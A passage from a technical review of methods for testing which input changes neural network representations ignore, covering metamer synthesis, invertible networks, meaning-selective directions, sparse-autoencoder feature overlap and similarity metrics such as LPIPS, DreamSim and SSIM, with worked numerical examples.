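Lin and colleagues checked the scores on cases with known answers by directly transforming one layer's activations. Invariance and equivariance were both near 1 for unchanged activations and near 0 for random ones. When the activations were shifted, rotated or rescaled, invariance dropped sharply but equivariance stayed above 0.85.

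In ResNet-18, an image classifier, equivariance was about 0.95 in early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Early layers therefore keep most of the information about position, and later layers become more tolerant of changes in it. Training on shifted, rotated and rescaled images raised both scores in the deepest layer, equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41. Kvinge and colleagues found that such training does not make layers more equivariant, but the two results can both be true because they required each channel to rotate with the image, whereas SEIS allows any linear rearrangement.

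The pattern was different in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its equivariance stayed between 0.44 and 0.59, and its invariance was only about 0.03 to 0.06 throughout. SEIS detects only linear relationships, so low scores on both measures do not prove that a layer has lost information. The layer could preserve everything in a form that no single matrix can recover.

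### Choosing changes for text

Rotations follow exact rules, but no formula generates every paraphrase of a sentence, so researchers have to write or collect examples. The test result can depend on which kinds of change they include.

In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) studied *function vectors* in Llama 3.1. A function vector summarises the task that a prompt demonstrates through examples, such as giving the opposite of a word, and is computed from the parts of the model that most affect its answer. The vectors for finding opposites were similar in English and French, which suggests that they represent the concept of an opposite. But when the researchers turned the tasks into multiple-choice questions, the vectors grouped by format instead, and those for finding opposites were similar to those for naming categories. A test that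 varied only the language would have missed this effect of format.

Opiełka and colleagues then selected the three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) whose outputs best tracked the concept. The resulting vectors were more invariant, though not perfectly so, with an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice versions.

### Finding directions that follow meaning

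Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, ran a large test with both harmless and meaningful changes. They built 1,400 groups of sentences, 57,400 in total, and tested nine language models with 4 to 16 billion parameters. Each group contains 41 sentences:

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | What is the official language of France? |
| Paraphrase | 20 | Which language holds official status in France? |
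| Nearby change of meaning | 10 | What is the national currency of France? |
| Change of topic | 10 | What is the longest river in South America? |

The researchers used half of the changed sentences in each group to look for directions in the activation that respond to meaning, and kept the other half for testing.

For every changed sentence, they subtracted the original's activation at the last token. They put these differences into two matrices, S_sc for changes of meaning (including topic) and S_sp for paraphrases. Each matrix is the average of ΔzΔzᵀ, where Δz is one difference. For a direction v of length 1, vᵀS_sc v is the average squared movement along v when the meaning changes, and vᵀS_sp v is the same for paraphrases. For simplicity, call these quantities variances. The method looks for directions where their ratio is largest:

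λ(v) = vᵀS_sc v / vᵀS_sp v

The best directions are solutions of S_sc v = λS_sp v, which is called a *generalised eigenvalue problem*. A small example with two directions shows why the ratio is useful:

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance under meaning change | 9 | 4 |
| Variance under paraphrase | 9 | 0.25 |
| Ratio | 1 | 16 |

Choosing the direction with the greatest variance would select direction 1, but that direction varies just as much when the meaning stays the same. The ratio selects direction 2, which varies less overall but responds mainly to meaning. Contrastive principal component analysis subtracts the paraphrase variance instead of dividing by it, and its choice depends on how much weight the paraphrases get. With full weight, the differences are 0 for direction 1 and 3.75 for direction 2, which favours direction 2, but with half weight they are 4.5 and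 3.875, which favours direction 1.

The ratio can be misleading when there are few examples. Most of the nine models have activations with 4,096 entries, but each group supplies only ten paraphrases for the search. Those ten show no variance in most directions, so Dasgupta and colleagues add a small number, such as 0.0001, to the paraphrase variance in every direction, as in whitening. A direction with a variance of 0.01 under meaning change and zero under the ten paraphrases then gets a ratio of 100, well above the 16 in the example. Rewording may really have no effect along that direction, or the activations may just happen not to vary along it in these ten paraphrases. The held-out half matters because only new paraphrases can distinguish these two cases.

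Ten changes of meaning can produce at most ten meaningful directions (those with a ratio above zero), but the researchers usually kept 32. Keeping 1, 10 or 32 made little difference to the results of the tests below.

### Swapping part of an activation

A direction that follows meaning may still have no effect on what the model does. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) demonstrates this by extending image networks' activations with entries that the classifier ignores. The added entries changed the measured invariance, often by a large amount, but left every prediction unchanged.

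Dasgupta and colleagues addressed this by intervening in the models. They split each activation into the part along the selected directions and the remainder. They then replaced the first part with the corresponding part from another sentence and let the model finish its computation. If the selected directions carry the meaning, a replacement from a paraphrase should hardly affect the model's prediction of the next token, while one from a sentence with a different meaning should change it.

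They measured the effect with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the original probabilities p and the new probabilities q:

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical. If the model initially gives two tokens a 50% chance each, a divergence of 0.04 (using natural logarithms) corresponds to a shift to about 64% and 36%, 0.38 to about 86% and 14%, and 0.98 to about 96% and 4%.

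| Source of the replacement | Selected directions | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.034–0.052 | 0.118–0.149 |
| Different meaning, same group | 0.337–0.427 | 0.109–0.138 |
| Another group | 0.974–0.986 | 0.014–0.105 |

The ranges cover the nine models, and the range in the bottom right cell also covers three example groups. Along the selected directions, changing the meaning within a group had about eight to ten times the effect of paraphrasing. The pattern also held on 200 problems that require combining facts, such as working out which country Maya lives in from her town and the town's location. In these problems, replacing the selected part had an average effect of 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for the remainder.

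These results are good evidence that the selected directions influence the output and respond to meaning. But part of the contrast follows from how the directions were chosen. Paraphrases barely move the activation along these directions, so a replacement from a paraphrase is a small change, which would usually have a small effect. A stronger test would move the activation by the same distance in random directions and check whether the output changes less.

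Effect sizes also depend on the layer. The main results average the four layers with the highest ratios. At layer 3 of Llama-3-8B, the effects were only 0.00004 for paraphrases and 0.0009 for changes of meaning, though the latter were still larger.

The remainder is harder to interpret. Replacing it with a paraphrase's remainder shifted the output about three times as much as replacing the selected part with a paraphrase's selected part. The effect on the output's meaning should have been small if the remainder contained only wording and style, so Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that it probably still carries some meaning, mixed with surface form. Oddly, a remainder from an unrelated group had less effect than one from a paraphrase. The method therefore finds some directions that respond strongly to meaning, but it does not cleanly separate meaning from wording in the activation.

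The data also limit the conclusion, because the sentences are synthetic and the study did not systematically test naturally occurring, multilingual or long texts. Each group has its own set of directions, so the method does not provide one filter for meaning that works on every input. The nearby changes in the published examples mostly replace what a question asks about, which is easier to detect than reversing the roles in "the lawyer saved the author". An extra test included negations and role reversals, but it measured only where the activations moved, not the effect of swaps on the output.

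A direction found from a few sentences might also have been different if the researcher had sampled other sentences. A set of directions can respond strongly to meaning in one sample without being reproducible, so *Fisher-IRG* (2026), which develops another way to find such directions, estimates them repeatedly from separate samples of the same group and checks whether they agree.

### Comparing active features

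Another approach breaks each activation into parts that researchers can try to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Here "feature" means a dictionary entry, such as one that becomes active for text about Olympic athletes, rather than a part of the input as in "feature similarity". Researchers can compare two inputs by the features they activate.

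Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used Serbian to separate meaning from its written form. Serbian has both a Latin and a Cyrillic script, and software can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, with paraphrases that native speakers checked, and ran them through Gemma-3-27B. The comparison used the features active at the last token, from a dictionary of 16,384. Karne measured overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of features active for both texts divided by the number active for at least one:

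J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two texts each activate 15 features and share 10, they activate 20 different features in total, so the index is 0.5. The average results over all layers were:

| What changes | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin script | 0.73 |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
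| Script, wording and language | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

With 15 active features per text, two texts with an overlap of 0.39 share about eight features, and two with an overlap of 0.13 share three or four. Texts with the same meaning therefore activate many of the same features even when they share no script, wording or language. The overlap for these texts peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declined.

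The difference between 0.39 and 0.13 may reflect a shared topic more than a shared meaning, as with any baseline of unrelated pairs. Karne's test did not include sentences with nearly the same words but different meanings.

Sparse autoencoders may also not find features that stay the same when the wording changes, since they are trained to reconstruct activations accurately from few features. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) found that this training was not enough to produce features that respond to changes in meaning but not to paraphrasing. The training also had to include examples of both kinds of change.

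Individual features were less reliable than the overall overlap suggests. Karne selected features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatically generated labels described a topic. At layer 53, these features failed to activate for 7.3% of English paraphrases, 25.6% of the Serbian versions in Latin script and 34.6% of those in Cyrillic. The two Serbian versions contain the same words, so at least some of these failures depend on the script.

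A model may still represent a concept when the expected feature is inactive, because a related feature may be active instead. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for Olympic athletes in Latin script and another for the same topic in Cyrillic. If the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a sentence each activate the feature for their own script and share two other features, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5, even though both versions activate features for the same three concepts. Low overlap can therefore make a model look more sensitive to script than it is.

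Merging features that make the same contribution to the rebuilt activation is one possible solution, but neither the features' directions nor when they are active is enough to decide whether they stand for the same concept. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved that two features can contribute in exactly the same direction without ever being active together, and that features that are always active together can contribute in perpendicular directions.

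## Searching for inputs the model cannot tell apart

When researchers choose input changes in advance, they can only find invariances they thought to test. A search can find others because it starts from an activation and looks for any input that produces it.

### Metamer synthesis

Training a network adjusts its parameters to reduce an error on fixed inputs. Metamer synthesis keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input instead:

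1. Run the reference input through the network and record its activation at the chosen layer.
2. Start from random noise.
3. Compute the activation of the current input and its relative error from the reference activation.
4. Calculate how the error changes with each input value, and take a small step in the direction that reduces it fastest. This is gradient descent.
5. If the result is not a valid input, project it back to one, for example by lowering any pixel value above the maximum.
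6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times, then check the match against the acceptance conditions.

For the earlier layer f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂, x₃), with the reference (3, 1, 2) and its activation (4, 2), the search can minimise the squared error (x₁ + x₂ − 4)² + (x₃ − 2)². At a starting point of (1, 5, 0), the slopes of this error are 4, 4 and −4. Subtracting 0.25 times each slope gives (0, 4, 1). The next two steps give (0, 4, 1.5) and (0, 4, 1.75), and the search approaches (0, 4, 2), which has the same activation as the reference.

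The starting point determines which metamer the search finds. In the example, the error does not depend on x₁ − x₂, so that difference stays at −4. A search that starts at (5, 1, 0) leads to (4, 0, 2), and one that starts at the reference stays there. With a linear layer, a metamer keeps whatever part of the starting input the layer discards. Feather and colleagues started from noise so that the search would not favour any class of object. Something similar to the linear case probably helps explain why many metamers from late layers of image networks look like noise.

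Step size determines whether the search settles. With a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.25, x₁ + x₂ jumps between 6 and 2 forever. Very small steps avoid this but may not get far enough in the time available. Feather and colleagues took 24,000 steps per metamer, limiting the length of each step to 1 at first and halving the limit every 3,000 steps.

Feather and colleagues also had to deal with slopes of zero. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x − 5) and its target is 2. At x = 1 the output is 0, and it stays 0 after any small change, so the slope doesn't show which way to move x. Noise produced many such zeros, so they treated the slope of the ReLU at the matched layer as 1 everywhere, which in this example would move x up to 7.

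Some researchers add a smoothness penalty, such as the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. In the three-number example, the penalty is (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)², which is 5 for the reference, 20 for (0, 4, 2) and 0 for (2, 2, 2). Since (2, 2, 2) also has the right activation, the search ends there from every starting point and no longer shows how varied the pre-image is. If no smooth input has the right activation, the penalty makes the match worse. Feather and colleagues found that smoothed metamers were easier for people to recognise but usually matched less closely. With the usual step size, these metamers also stayed close to plain grey, so the researchers tried steps 16 times as long. They left the penalty out of their main experiments because it can hide the differences that metamers are meant to reveal.

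### Inputs made of zeros and ones

Gradient descent needs inputs that can change by small amounts, but many datasets use zeros and ones, for example to record whether a document contains each word in a list. A search could adjust a continuous score for each entry and round it, but a small change in the score usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the slope is zero.

Xu and colleagues get around this with a *straight-through estimator*, which uses the rounded values to compute the activation but calculates slopes as if there were no rounding. A function called the sigmoid turns each score into a number P between 0 and 1. The entries with the highest P become ones and the rest zeros, with the same proportion of ones as in the reference. If H is the resulting list, the network receives

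X′ = P + stopgrad(H − P)

where "stopgrad" means that the calculation of slopes treats the term in brackets as a constant. X′ therefore has the value of H but the slope of P.

Suppose a layer computes 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ + 3x₄, and the reference is (1, 0, 1, 0), with activation 4. If P starts at (0.55, 0.70, 0.30, 0.50), setting its two highest entries to one and the rest to zero gives the input (1, 1, 0, 0), with activation 3. The slopes of the squared error with respect to the four input entries are −4, −2, −4 and −6. For simplicity, we move P directly against these slopes with a step size of 0.05, which gives (0.75, 0.80, 0.50, 0.80). The second and fourth entries are now highest, so the input becomes (0, 1, 0, 1). Its activation is 4, the same as the reference's, but the two inputs have no ones in common.

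Fixing the proportion of ones prevents the search from matching an activation by filling the input with ones, but it also rules out equivalents with more or fewer ones. Xu and colleagues describe the proportion as learnable, but in their formula it affects only H, which has no slope, so gradient descent would leave the proportion at its starting value.

They also add a multiple of the average of P(1 − P) to the error, to stop P from reaching 0 or 1 too early. P(1 − P) is largest at 0.5, so this works only if the multiple is negative, since a positive one pushes P towards 0 or 1.

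The same method can search over a graph's edges, recorded as a one for each pair of connected nodes. In both cases the slopes only estimate the effect of flipping an entry, so the search can miss matches that exist.

### Exact matches from an invertible network

Gradient descent gives approximate matches. Jacobsen and colleagues obtained exact ones by building an *invertible* network, which has as many outputs as inputs and discards nothing until the end. The first few outputs, z_s, are the class scores. The classifier ignores the others, z_n. To make an equivalent image, the researchers take the class scores of one image, join them to the remaining outputs of another and run the network F backwards:

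x\* = F⁻¹(z_s from image 1, z_n from image 2)

Adding x₁ − x₂ as a third output makes the three-number example invertible. The reference (3, 1, 2) then gives (4, 2) and a remainder of 2, while (1, 5, 0) gives (6, 0) and a remainder of −4. Combining the reference's (4, 2) with the second input's remainder of −4 and solving for the input gives (0, 4, 2) in a single calculation. This is the same metamer that gradient descent approached from (1, 5, 0).

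On both MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, the combined image looked like the one that supplied the ignored outputs. This meant that almost any image content could produce any set of class scores. The invertible network was about as accurate as ordinary networks of its time, with an ImageNet error of 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG-19 and 24.7% for ResNet-50. To check whether the problem was specific to invertible networks, Jacobsen and colleagues used 3,000 steps of gradient descent to match the class scores of an ordinary ResNet, and found the same failure.

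They blame the usual training objective, *cross-entropy*, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. Once a network predicts the training labels well from some of the evidence, using the rest reduces the penalty very little. They illustrate this with points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10. A classifier that ignores the last coordinate can separate the sampled points perfectly, because the other 99 coordinates contain nearly all of a typical point's length. But changing the last coordinate of an inner point from 0 to about 9.95 moves it to the outer sphere without changing the classifier's score. A known rule determines the correct class here, so this is clearly over-invariance.

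The argument can be put in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a label y and an input x,

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The last term is what the ignored outputs add once the class scores are known. Cross-entropy training increases the first term on the training data, but it does not stop z_n from containing the same evidence, or other evidence that would matter on unusual inputs. On MNIST, a second classifier trained only on the ignored outputs had a test error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% for the class scores.

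Jacobsen and colleagues propose an alternative, *independence cross-entropy*:

loss = −log p(correct class | z_s) + log q(correct class | z_n)

Here p is the probability from the class scores and q is that from the second classifier. The second classifier learns to predict the label from z_n, while the network learns to make that prediction fail. A further term encourages z_s and z_n to be statistically independent.

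This raised the second classifier's error from 0.34% to 27.70%, while the error of the class scores stayed almost the same, at 0.38%. In the examples shown, changing the ignored outputs altered a digit's style but not which digit it was. However, random guessing among ten digits would give an error of about 90%, so the ignored outputs still contained a lot of information about the label. The paper's theorem guarantees that the scores keep all the label information when the data shift in certain ways, but it assumes that the ignored outputs contain none.

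The researchers also tested the new loss on digits with a misleading clue. In one version, a single added pixel revealed the class by its position during training but was missing at test time. The invertible network's test error was 57.1% with ordinary training and 34.7% with the new loss. In another version, the background texture revealed the class during training but was random at test time, and the new loss reduced the error from 73.7% to 60.0%. The new loss helped but did not solve the problem. All these tests used variants of MNIST rather than ImageNet.

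### Searching as far away as possible

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) introduced *Stretch-and-Squeeze*, which searches for inputs that maximize ("stretch") the distance from a reference input at one stage of the network while minimizing ("squeeze") the change in a single unit at a later stage. The earlier stage can be the pixels themselves, and the unit can be a final score, such as the one for "cup".

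The method needs no slopes, so it can be used on a system whose inner workings are inaccessible, such as a brain. An image generator, a neural network trained on natural images, turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Each round produces 50 pictures and ranks them on both goals. One picture beats another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. For example, a picture at distance 100 that changes the unit by 1 beats one at distance 80 that changes it by 2. If the second picture were instead at distance 150 and changed the unit by 3, neither would beat the other, and the method would rank the first higher because it changes the unit less. The best 30% guide the next round, and the search runs for up to 500 rounds.

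The matched images only loosely preserve the unit's activation. When Tausani and colleagues stretched pixels in a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes, the unit's activation fell by an average of 34% from its value for an image designed to excite it. Most of the resulting images still excited the unit more than 99.9% of natural images did, so they show what the unit still responds to strongly rather than what leaves its activation the same. Stretching pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a late layer changed viewpoint or the number of objects.

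Tausani and colleagues also compared their images with metamers made from the same 120 photographs. The table shows the results for a standard ResNet-50. Each distance is measured from the reference photograph at the layer named in that row. The last two columns show how often other standard networks chose the correct category out of 12.

| Layer | Distance: metamers | Distance: Stretch-and-Squeeze | Distance: two photos of the same category | Recognised: metamers | Recognised: Stretch-and-Squeeze |
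|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.8 | 281 | 143 | 99.9% | 39.7% |
| Middle | 978 | 1,935 | 1,478 | 93.9% | 47.6% |
| Late | 357 | 858 | 385 | 31.0% | 77.9% |

A metamer has to match the reference at the chosen layer, while an image produced by Stretch-and-Squeeze has to differ from the reference there and preserve the class score. The two methods therefore produce different distances at that layer by design. A metamer with a small distance at a late layer could still have completely different pixels from the reference.

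The late-layer metamers in this comparison were also poor matches, at a distance of 357 from their references, almost as far apart as two different photographs of the same category. Their low recognisability is therefore weak evidence of what the network discards. The adversarially trained network's metamers were much closer to their references, at a distance of 8, compared with 239 between photographs. Standard networks recognised 99.4% of these closer metamers but only 72.1% of the corresponding Stretch-and-Squeeze images.

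The image generator may also make the results more recognisable. It favours natural-looking pictures, much as a smoothness penalty does, so the search could miss a noise-like input that activates the unit just as strongly.

### Looking through real data

A simpler option is to compute the model's activations on a large collection of real inputs and look for pairs whose activations are unusually close. This requires no optimisation, and every input it finds is real. Even 100,000 inputs give about five billion pairs to search.

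The pairs with the closest activations are often uninteresting, like the near-identical pieces of code in the collision tests by Nikolaou and colleagues. A search for over-invariance should therefore look for dissimilar inputs with close activations, and pass those pairs to the judge. The search can only find inputs that are in the collection. If one input in a million matches a given reference, a random collection of 100,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing a match.

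### Why text is harder to search

Gradient descent cannot adjust words directly because text is discrete. It can adjust a token's embedding, and we can then pick the nearest real token, but the embedding that reproduces the activation may not belong to any token.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, measured how often this kind of search succeeds when the answer is known to exist. They tried to recover ten-token passages from the last-layer activations of GPT-2, one token at a time. For each position, they adjusted the embedding by gradient descent, then tried the nearest real tokens in turn until one reproduced the activation. With a limit of 250 gradient steps per token, they recovered about 14% of the passages completely, and with a limit of 2,000 steps, about 84%. Raising the number of nearby tokens they could check from 2,000 to 10,000, while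 keeping the 2,000-step limit, increased this to 97.5%. Most of the errors were on common function words, which have many close neighbours.

Nikolaou and colleagues developed a faster method, SIPIT, which tests real tokens throughout the search. In a comparison by Słowikowski and Majewski, it recovered all 100 passages. Both methods need the activation at every position. Because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, a search can identify each token before moving to the next. With a vocabulary of 50,000, finding ten tokens this way takes at most 500,000 checks, while testing every combination would take about 10⁴⁷.

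Finding a different text with nearly the same activation is harder. Matching every position closely enough would recover the original text, so the search has to match only the last position or an average, and it can then no longer work token by token. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient search from the last activation alone to future work. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* notes that even a model's output can identify its prompt, citing studies that often recovered the input text from the next-token probabilities.

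### What a search can prove

Each method samples a different part of the possible inputs:

| Method | What stays the same | Inputs it can reach | Inputs it tends to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamer synthesis | A whole layer, approximately | Any valid input | Ones that resemble the start |
| Invertible network | All class scores, exactly | Every input with those scores | Ones that resemble the second image |
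| Stretch-and-Squeeze | One unit, loosely | Images the generator can make | Ones far from the reference |
| Looking through real data | Any chosen activation, within a tolerance | Inputs in the collection | Near-duplicates |

One successful search proves that, at the tolerance used, there is another input the model treats as equivalent. If the judge finds that the two inputs differ in a way that matters, the search also proves that the model is over-invariant. Both conclusions hold however unlikely the search was to find that input.

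A failed search proves much less than a successful one. Every search for a metamer has at least one exact solution, the reference itself, so a poor match shows only that the search failed to find a solution. Słowikowski and Majewski failed to recover most passages in 250 steps, though each had an exact solution. Xu and colleagues therefore go too far in suggesting, from an unsuccessful search over edges, that two graph networks have no structural metamers.

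If every search that finds a good match ends at the reference, that is better evidence that no other input matches, but it still isn't proof. For the function x² and the reference 2, gradient descent with small steps from any positive start converges to 2 and never finds −2, which gives the same output. Ruling out other matches requires a mathematical argument, such as the theorem that different prompts almost surely have different activations.

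Neither outcome shows how large the pre-image is. The number of different metamers found over repeated runs depends partly on the search method, and Feather and colleagues note that theirs may not sample metamers evenly. Tausani and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the set of images that excite one unit has, using 500 images for each of three stretching layers. One estimation method gave 10 to 30 dimensions and another gave 230 to 340.

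A search also does not show how often equivalent inputs occur in use, which depends on the inputs the system receives. In the three-number example, if each input value is a whole number from 0 to 9, five of the 1,000 possible inputs have the activation (4, 2). If the first two numbers are takings from two tills and the second till is always closed, only one of those five, (4, 0, 2), can occur. To estimate the frequency, a researcher needs a random sample of real inputs. If none of 10,000 independently sampled inputs matches a given reference, the true rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

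## Scoring how alike the inputs are in features and in structure

When two inputs have matching activations, comparing the inputs themselves can show how much the model has discarded. A low similarity score means that the model has discarded a large difference, though only the judge can decide whether that difference matters. The scores can mislead, because one that looks low may be well above the score for unrelated inputs. A metric may also be insensitive to the same differences as the model, which makes over-invariance look appropriate.

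### Cosine on raw features

The simplest measure of feature similarity is the cosine between the inputs' raw values, before any network has processed them. Suppose each document is a list of zeros and ones marking which words from a fixed vocabulary it contains. If one document contains m of these words, another contains n, and they share s, the cosine is s/√(mn). Two documents with ten words each that share one word therefore score 0.1.

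Whether 0.1 is low depends on what unrelated inputs score. Suppose two lists have d entries, and each entry is one with probability p, independently of all the others. The lists then share about dp² ones and contain about dp each, so

chance cosine ≈ dp² / √(dp × dp) = p

A score of 0.1 is far below chance when half the entries are ones, but ten times the chance level when 1% are.

For a single pair, a score ten times the chance level can be weak evidence of similarity. If two unrelated documents each contain ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000, the chance level is 0.01, but almost 10% of the time they share at least one word and so score at least 0.1. Scoring 1,000 such pairs together leaves the chance level at 0.01 but reduces the standard deviation to about 0.001, so a joint score of 0.1 would be about 90 standard deviations above chance.

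The formula also assumes that all words are equally common. Suppose ten of the 1,000 words each appear in half of all documents, and the other 990 are rare enough that a document still has ten words on average. Unrelated documents then often share the common words, and the chance level rises from 0.01 to about 0.25. When entries take values other than zero and one, the chance level is roughly μ²/(μ² + σ²), where μ is the mean of the entries and σ is their standard deviation. For example, two images made of random pixels, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, have a cosine of about 0.75. The safest way to find the chance level is to score unrelated real inputs.

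Many inputs are tables, such as a graph in which each node may have its own row of attributes. Xu and colleagues treat the whole table as one long list and compute a single cosine. Computing a cosine for each row and taking the mean can give a very different answer. Suppose one node has 90 ones that are the same in both inputs, and nine other nodes each have a single one that is in a different column in the second input. The cosine over the whole table is 90/99, or 0.91, but the mean over rows is only 0.1. The whole-table cosine gives more weight to rows with larger norms, while the mean over rows weights every node equally. The mean is usually more relevant if a model makes a separate prediction for each node.

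### Learned metrics for images

The cosine similarity between raw pixel values is a poor guide to how similar two images look. A row of pixels (0, 1, 0, 1) shifted by one place becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), and the cosine of the two rows is 0, although a person would hardly notice the shift in a fine texture. Learned perceptual metrics are meant to solve this by comparing the activations an image network computes from the pixels.

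The best-known learned measure of image similarity is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It runs both images through a trained network and takes the activations at several layers. At each position in a layer, it rescales the activations to length 1, subtracts one image's values from the other's and squares the differences. It then multiplies these by learned weights, averages over positions and adds the results across layers. The weights come from human judgments in a dataset called BAPPS. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that BAPPS contains about 484,000 judgments from two tasks. In one, people chose which of two distorted image patches was closer to a reference. In the other, they decided whether a distorted patch looked the same as the reference. A newer metric, DreamSim, is trained on judgments about larger changes to whole images.

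A single score cannot show which aspects of two images are alike. For *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), Wang, Nitzan and colleagues collected about a million judgments on sets of three generated images. People picked the image that differed most from the other two in a named aspect, such as lighting or pose. The table shows how often each method agreed with a randomly chosen person.

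| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% |
| LPIPS | 46.2% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, told the aspect | 58.4% |
| Another person | 67.5% |

LPIPS and DreamSim give the same answer whichever aspect is being compared, and this accounts for some of their errors. Gemini was told the aspect and still did much worse than people. Wang and colleagues then trained a model on people's judgments to compare images in whichever aspect the user names, and it came within 2.8 percentage points of the agreement between people. A metric like this is useful for testing whether a network ignores a particular property, such as colour.

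People in these studies say which image is closer but not by how much, so a distance of 0.4 may not mean twice as much change as 0.2. *UniSlider* (2026) tested this by asking people which of two edits had changed an image more and using the answers to build a scale of perceived change. DreamSim and the metric by Wang and colleagues fitted the scale best, followed by LPIPS. The metrics matched the amount of perceived change about as well as they matched the order of the edits from least to most changed, so treating their distances as amounts seems reasonable for edits of this kind.

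*Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) found DreamSim more informative than LPIPS on corrupted images. Of the three metrics compared in *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026), DreamSim most consistently rated two pieces of a real texture as more alike than a real piece and a generated imitation.

However, these metrics are themselves activation similarities, so using them to check another network is circular. Take the earlier layer that computes (x₁ + x₂, x₃), and suppose the metric's network computes (x₁ + x₂, 2x₃). Within each network, the inputs (3, 1, 2) and (0, 4, 2) have identical activations. The metric would therefore give a distance of zero and make the layer's invariance look appropriate, even though the raw inputs have a cosine similarity of only 0.48.

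Agreement between two learned metrics is weak evidence that either is right. *What Comes Next?* (2026) scored 32 image-generating systems with DreamSim and with the similarity of activations from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The two sets of average scores had a correlation of −0.982, which is negative because DreamSim measures distance rather than similarity. But DreamSim's default version uses CLIP as one of its components, which accounts for some of this agreement.

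### Text embeddings

A *text embedding* is an activation that summarises a whole text, and the cosine of two embeddings is the usual measure of how similar the texts are. This measure has the same circularity problem, and it tends to reflect wording more than meaning.

Frias separated the effect of wording from that of the decision by pairing each instruction with four kinds of partner: the same or the opposite decision, each in similar or different words. In all nine configurations tested, pairs with similar wording scored above pairs with different wording in at least 97.5% of comparisons. When wording was held equal, pairs with the same decision scored above pairs with opposite decisions in only 44.0% to 81.5% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

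In ordinary writing, a sentence that reverses another's meaning often shares more of its words than a faithful rewrite does. In Frias's data, a natural reversal had a Jaccard index of about 0.72 with the original's words, because it changed only one or two of them, while a faithful rewrite had an index of only 0.06. When Frias compared the two kinds of pairs, every reversal scored higher on embedding similarity than every rewrite in 13 of 18 tests. This comparison makes embeddings look worse than they are, because it does not hold the wording equal.

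Medical text has similar examples. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared "Evidence of tumour" with "No evidence of tumour" using three embedding models and got cosine similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. For "History of diabetes" and its negation, the same models gave 0.82, 0.56 and 0.97.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, explain how this happens even in an ideal embedding that stores the property of interest, c, separately from everything else, z:

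cosine = (c·c′ + z·z′) / (√(‖c‖² + ‖z‖²) √(‖c′‖² + ‖z′‖²))

Suppose c has length 1 and points in opposite directions for the two texts, while z is identical and has a squared length of 24. The cosine similarity is (−1 + 24)/25, or 0.92, even though the texts are opposite on the property that matters.

An embedding may still contain a negation that cosine similarity barely reflects. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" moved the text embeddings of a vision-language model in a fairly consistent direction, by about 31% of their length. If the embeddings before and after the change have equal length, their cosine similarity is still about 0.95. Embedding similarity is therefore better treated as a rough measure of topic and wording, and reported next to a count of shared words, which needs no network.

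Counts can measure structure in text too. The word counts of "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have a cosine similarity of 1, but their counts of ordered pairs of adjacent words have a cosine similarity of 0.

### SSIM and local image pattern

The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares images through small windows, usually 11 by 11 pixels. Let μ be the average brightness in a window, σ² the variance of its pixels, and σ_AB the covariance between the pixels of images A and B. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) gives the usual formula:

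SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)(2σ_AB + C₂) / ((μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂))

The terms with μ compare brightness, and those with σ compare contrast and pattern. The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero, and are 0.0001 and 0.0009 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. The image's score is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1, unrelated patterns score near 0, and opposite patterns can score close to −1.

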